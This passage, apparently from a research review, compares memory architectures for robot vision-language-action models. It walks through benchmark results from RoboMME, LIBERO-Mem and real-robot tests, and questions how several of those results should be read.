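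Robots also repeat finished steps. In *HELM*, Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated robot that put a mug in a cabinet at step 12 and tried to put it there again at step 52. They ran OpenVLA, an open model, on 200 attempts at long tasks and attributed 41% of its 83 failures to lost memory. That figure is doubtful. The shares for the three kinds of failure add up to exactly 100%, although 18% of failures were counted under more than one kind, which is possible only if many others got no label. The memory category also includes trying to open a drawer that is already open. The latest image may well show the open drawer, so poor recognition could be the cause.

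### When the latest image is not enough

Let *v*ₜ be the image at time *t*, *l* the instruction and *a*ₜ the robot's action. A model without memory chooses its action from *P*(*a*ₜ | *v*ₜ, *l*). It loses nothing by ignoring the earlier images if *P*(*a*ₜ | *v*₁, …, *v*ₜ, *l*) = *P*(*a*ₜ | *v*ₜ, *l*). *Rethinking Progression of Memory State in Robotic Manipulation* (Chung, Hanyu and colleagues, 2026) calls a task non-Markovian, or history-dependent, when the two probabilities differ. Such a task contains moments that look the same but require different actions.

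Suppose a robot has to lift a bowl and put it back on its plate three times, then stop. The camera shows the same bowl on the same plate after the second and the third time, but the robot should lift the bowl again only after the second.

If a model without memory lifts the bowl with probability *q* each time it rests on the plate, it makes exactly *n* lifts with probability *q*ⁿ(1 − *q*). This is highest at *q* = *n*/(*n* + 1), where the model succeeds 10.5% of the time for three lifts and 4.9% for seven. In a perfect three-lift demonstration, the bowl rests on the plate four times and the demonstrator lifts it after three of them. Imitating such demonstrations therefore leads to the same *q*, 3/4, and adding more of them would not help.

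### Fourteen memory designs on one model

Dai, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboMME*, built 16 history-dependent tasks for a simulated robot arm at a table. They fall into four groups:

- **Counting:** for example, moving a cube a set number of times, or pressing a button when a sliding cube reaches its target for, say, the third time.
- **Permanence:** finding the cube of a given colour after containers have covered all the cubes. In two of the four tasks the containers then swap places, as in the shell game.
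- **Reference:** picking out a particular object, such as a cube that lit up briefly earlier on.
- **Imitation:** copying a movement from a video, such as a path across a set of targets.

Dai and colleagues then trained 14 versions of π0.5, each with a different form of memory, on the same 1,600 demonstrations. Two versions received the current step in words from a second model, six received visual tokens from earlier frames, and six received a fixed-size recurrent summary. The table gives success rates for the best version in each of these three groups and for MemER, an earlier system that stores selected frames and uses them to write the next step.

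| Memory | All 16 tasks | Move a cube *n* times | Press at the right pass | Find hidden cube | Find it after swaps | Copy a path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 42.9 | 6.7 | 20.4 | 18.7 | 2.9 |
| Written steps with image coordinates | 32.7 | 92.7 | 0 | 88.7 | 30.7 | 6.7 |
| Sampled frames | 44.5 | 87.3 | 42.0 | 32.7 | 24.4 | 53.6 |
| Recurrent summary | 22.4 | 63.8 | 4.0 | 31.8 | 19.6 | 3.1 |
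| MemER | 42.4 | 79.3 | 0 | 81.3 | 38.0 | 16.7 |
| People | 90.5 | 100 | 78.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 84.0 |

Written steps worked well when a short phrase could hold the necessary information. For the hidden cube, the phrase had to include the cube's image coordinates, and without them success fell from 88.7% to 34.2%. A phrase describes a path or a cube's speed poorly, and the sampled frames did much better on those tasks.

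The model that wrote the steps received only the current image and its own earlier steps. It succeeded 24% of the time in a version of the hidden-cube task where the containers come down while the robot is pressing a button. MemER, which kept earlier images, succeeded 72% of the time. The recurrent versions did barely better than having no memory. Dai and colleagues suspect that adding shallow recurrent layers to a finished model made training unstable.

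Precise movement was also an obstacle. When the simulator supplied the correct step and coordinates every time, success rose to 84.1% overall but was only 15.6% on inserting a peg. People had an easier job in this respect because they chose each step from a list and a program moved the arm.

### Object slots

Chung and colleagues built a second test, LIBERO-Mem, with ten simulated tasks. In six, the robot lifts a bowl or bottle and puts it back one to seven times. In two, it rearranges identical bowls using a spare plate. In the last two, it puts cream cheese in the nearest basket, then moves either that basket or the empty one to the centre, so it must remember which basket holds the cheese.

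Their own system, Embodied-SlotSSM, gives each object a separate memory:

1. An attention module divides the image among 16 slots, which are vectors meant to describe one object each.
2. Each slot starts from its value in the previous frame, so it tends to stay with the same object.
3. A recurrent network updates every slot separately. In training, it has to predict what the slot contained shortly before and what it will contain shortly afterwards.
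4. Another module relates the slots to the current image, and a language model turns the result into a movement.

Two identical bowls can therefore have different histories. This resembles the written object tables described earlier, except that the entries are learned numbers that nobody can read directly.

Embodied-SlotSSM completed 14.8% of the subgoals in LIBERO-Mem, compared with 5.0% for π0, which has no memory. However, the version that Chung and colleagues tested received the correct subgoal from the simulator, such as "bowl 1 on plate 3", so the slots did not have to track progress by themselves. Poor movement probably also lowered the scores, since no system completed any part of the task of lifting a bottle once, which requires very little memory.

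### Records of what changed

Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LTM*, store the changes between images instead of the images:

1. A pretrained network compares each image with the one before and describes the difference in 32 numbers. Its original training required these numbers to be enough to rebuild the second image from the first, which encourages it to leave out whatever stayed the same.
2. A small network converts the 32 numbers into one token.
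3. π0.5 receives the instruction, all these tokens in order and the current image. If the task starts with a demonstration video, it also gets the first frame of the video and of its own attempt.

On LIBERO-Mem, this system completed 80.5% of the tasks, and the next best system in the comparison completed 42.5%. Embodied-SlotSSM completed none when scored this way. LTM succeeded on every attempt at the two basket tasks but on only 25% of attempts to rotate three bowls.

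In a control experiment on RoboMME, Sun and colleagues replaced the transition tokens with fixed random ones, which show how much time has passed but contain no information about what happened. Success was 44.5%, compared with 57.7% with the real tokens and 23.1% with neither. So elapsed time accounted for more of the gain than the content of the transitions did. Each repetition in these simulated tasks probably takes about as long as the last, which makes elapsed time a fair substitute for a count, but timing would be less regular in a kitchen.

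Training on ten times as many demonstrations raised the score to 87.5%. The robot then found the hidden cube every time when the containers stayed still, but only 74% and 62% of the time in the two tasks with swaps. To check whether the tokens contained information about the swaps, Sun and colleagues trained a separate model to follow balls under six cups. It named the final positions correctly in 97.9% of games when trained with labels for every swap, but in only 2.4% when trained with labels for just the final positions. RecurrentVLM depended on intermediate labels in the same way.

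### Recent video and a written summary

MEM, which Torne and colleagues built into π0.6, uses two kinds of memory because a robot needs different details about the last few seconds and the last ten minutes:

1. A high-level part reads the current image, the task and a short written summary of what the robot has done. It writes the next step, such as picking up a bowl, and an updated summary.
2. A low-level part receives that step and a series of recent images, and produces the movements. Its vision encoder merges information from the older images into the tokens for the current one, so the model has no more tokens to process than it would for a single image.

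The recent images cover between five seconds and about a minute. To make training examples for the summaries, Torne and colleagues gave a language model the list of steps in each recording, with each step marked as a success or failure, and asked it to keep only what still mattered. For instance, it could leave out the colours of three bowls, but not the cabinet they were in.

The researchers tested MEM on real robots, in tasks that required up to 15 minutes of memory. In one, the robot gathered the ingredients and cookware for a recipe in a kitchen that was not in its training data. In another, it put food away, wiped the worktops and washed dishes. The robot needed both kinds of memory. Without the recent images, it could lose track of how long it had been washing a plate and get stuck on that step. The written summary let it track its progress through the recipe and remember to close doors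 it had opened.

The model performed considerably worse when it received a list of all its earlier steps instead of a summary. People who demonstrate a task usually pick up a bowl once, so the model had rarely seen lists that repeat the same step, as happens when a robot keeps missing the bowl. The summary leaves out failed attempts, but the recent images still show them, which helps the robot adjust. After extra training on human corrections, it responded to a failed attempt by changing the height of its grip or opening a fridge door from the other side.

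### The whole history in context

*SimpleMemVLA* has no separate memory. In its usual configuration it works as follows:

1. The system samples the main camera twice a second and keeps the last 60 seconds, which makes up to 120 frames and about 5,600 tokens, with timestamps.
2. Qwen3.5-4B reads these frames, the current images from the robot's wrists and the instruction, and writes one sentence naming the current step.
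3. A second network turns the model's activations for that sentence into movements. It never receives the frames from the main camera.
4. While the robot moves, the system processes the history that the next decision will share with this one. This cuts the time per decision from 1.02 seconds to 0.68.

The developers argue that any dedicated memory requires choosing what to keep before anyone knows what will matter. To test this, they replaced the full history with three smaller memories, using the same model and training data. The table compares them with LTM on the same RoboMME tasks as before.

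| System | All 16 tasks | Move a cube *n* times | Press at the right pass | Find hidden cube | Find it after swaps | Copy a path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleMemVLA, full history | 88.3 | 100 | 92 | 100 | 90 | 94 |
| Eight frames without timestamps | 31.5 | 34 | 38 | 76 | 20 | 10 |
| History compressed to 64 tokens | 22.6 | 50 | 16 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Recurrent state of 16 tokens | 20.6 | 36 | 6 | 26 | 30 | 10 |
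| LTM | 58.5 | 99.3 | 100 | 72.7 | 34 | 60 |
| LTM, ten times the demonstrations | 87.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 74 | 98 |
| The same, with at most 200 transition tokens | 84.0 | 100 | 82 | 100 | 62 | 96 |

The model does use its history. When the developers blanked out one completed move in the earlier footage of the counting task, the robot counted one fewer and made an extra move. Blanking out a stretch with no completed move did not change the count.

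The comparison with smaller memories is less conclusive because it changes both the size and the type of memory. LTM's results suggest that a compact memory can perform nearly as well as the full history, at least with many more demonstrations. SimpleMemVLA also benefited from training recordings in which a large model had labelled the current step throughout.

*SimpleMemVLA* also points out that its 88.3% beats the 84.1% that π0.5 reached with perfect written steps, and concludes that written records discard information the robot needs. But π0.5 with perfect steps did better on the Reference tasks, 95.2% to 82.5%, and fell behind mainly on tasks that require precise movement. The two systems also use different base models.

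### Does a robot need a separate memory?

Zeng and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that longer context is not enough. When they increased OpenVLA's history from 8 steps to 32, its success rate on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long simulated tasks, rose only from 58.4% to 63.8%. With 64 steps it reached 65.1%. HELM, which adds a store of past images, a network that predicts failures and a way to undo them, reached 81.5%.

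The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. LIBERO-Long tasks have five or six parts each, but a robot can usually see which parts it has finished. Chung and colleagues classify the full LIBERO collection as a test in which the current image is enough. On LIBERO-Long, *SimpleMemVLA* lists scores of 95.0% for its own system and 94.5% for OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA that it groups with the models without added memory. Most of OpenVLA's failures therefore can't come from a need for memory. Even when Zeng and colleagues told OpenVLA which parts were complete, it succeeded only 72.4% of the time.

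The base model matters as well. Zeng and colleagues used OpenVLA without further training. Chung and colleagues describe OpenVLA as acting on the current image alone, so it had little chance to learn how to use 32 images. Qwen3.5-4B, however, had learned from timestamped video before its developers trained it on robot histories. Torne and colleagues tested this directly and found that the robot used memory noticeably worse when they added it only in the final stage of training than when they had also included it earlier.

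History length looks like the weakest explanation. The robot tried to put the mug in the cabinet again 40 steps after first placing it there, so a 32-step history would have missed the first placement and a 64-step history would have included it. Yet extending the history from 32 to 64 steps raised OpenVLA's overall success by only 1.3 points. Length matters when a task depends on an old event and the model can use the frames that show it, as in the SimpleMemVLA task that failed once the window shrank to 15 seconds. Nobody has yet fully separated the factors, for example by training OpenVLA on long histories and testing it on RoboMME.

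The evidence against dedicated memory also comes from short tasks. SimpleMemVLA's window never exceeded 126 seconds in these tests. The 20-minute kitchen clip would take about 112,000 tokens, which fits in the model's context window, but the developers measured only speed at such lengths, not task success. MEM's tasks lasted far longer, and the two systems have not been tested on the same tasks.

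Work on dedicated memories has continued. *Mem4Act* (2026) builds one of fixed size, and *Dual-Stream Memory for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) combines two kinds, reaching 49.2% on RoboMME. However, the combination did worse on the Counting and Permanence tasks than one of its parts did alone. *ActMem* (November 2026), by contrast, puts the whole timestamped history in one context, as SimpleMemVLA does, but adds a mechanism that directs attention to the current view, because a growing history competes with the visual detail the robot needs to act.

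### Tests on real robots

All of MEM's results come from real robots. Those for HELM and Embodied-SlotSSM come only from simulation. The other studies relied mainly on simulation and added smaller real tests:

| Study | Real task | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Four tasks modelled on RoboMME | 4 of 40 | 19 of 40 (written steps), 25 of 40 (sampled frames) |
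| Sun and colleagues | Put one to four objects in a bag, then stop | 11.25% | 82.5% |
| *SimpleMemVLA* | Cover three coloured blocks, then uncover them in a set order | not reported | 35 of 60 |
| *SimpleMemVLA* | Move a block, then return it to its original place | not reported | 28 of 40 |

Dai and colleagues found the same pattern as in simulation. Written steps worked better for counting out fruit (9 of 10 attempts succeeded, against 6 with sampled frames), and sampled frames worked better for copying a drawn pattern (8 of 10, against 2 with written steps). In the two *SimpleMemVLA* tasks, guessing would give the right order one time in six and the right place one time in four, so the robot was clearly using its memory. Most of its failures were execution errors, such as a missed grasp.

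In Sun and colleagues' test, the robot without memory tended to keep picking up objects until the box held about as many as were usually left at the end of a demonstration. It relied on how the box looked rather than on how many objects it had moved, so it would stop too early if the box started out nearly empty and too late if it started out full.
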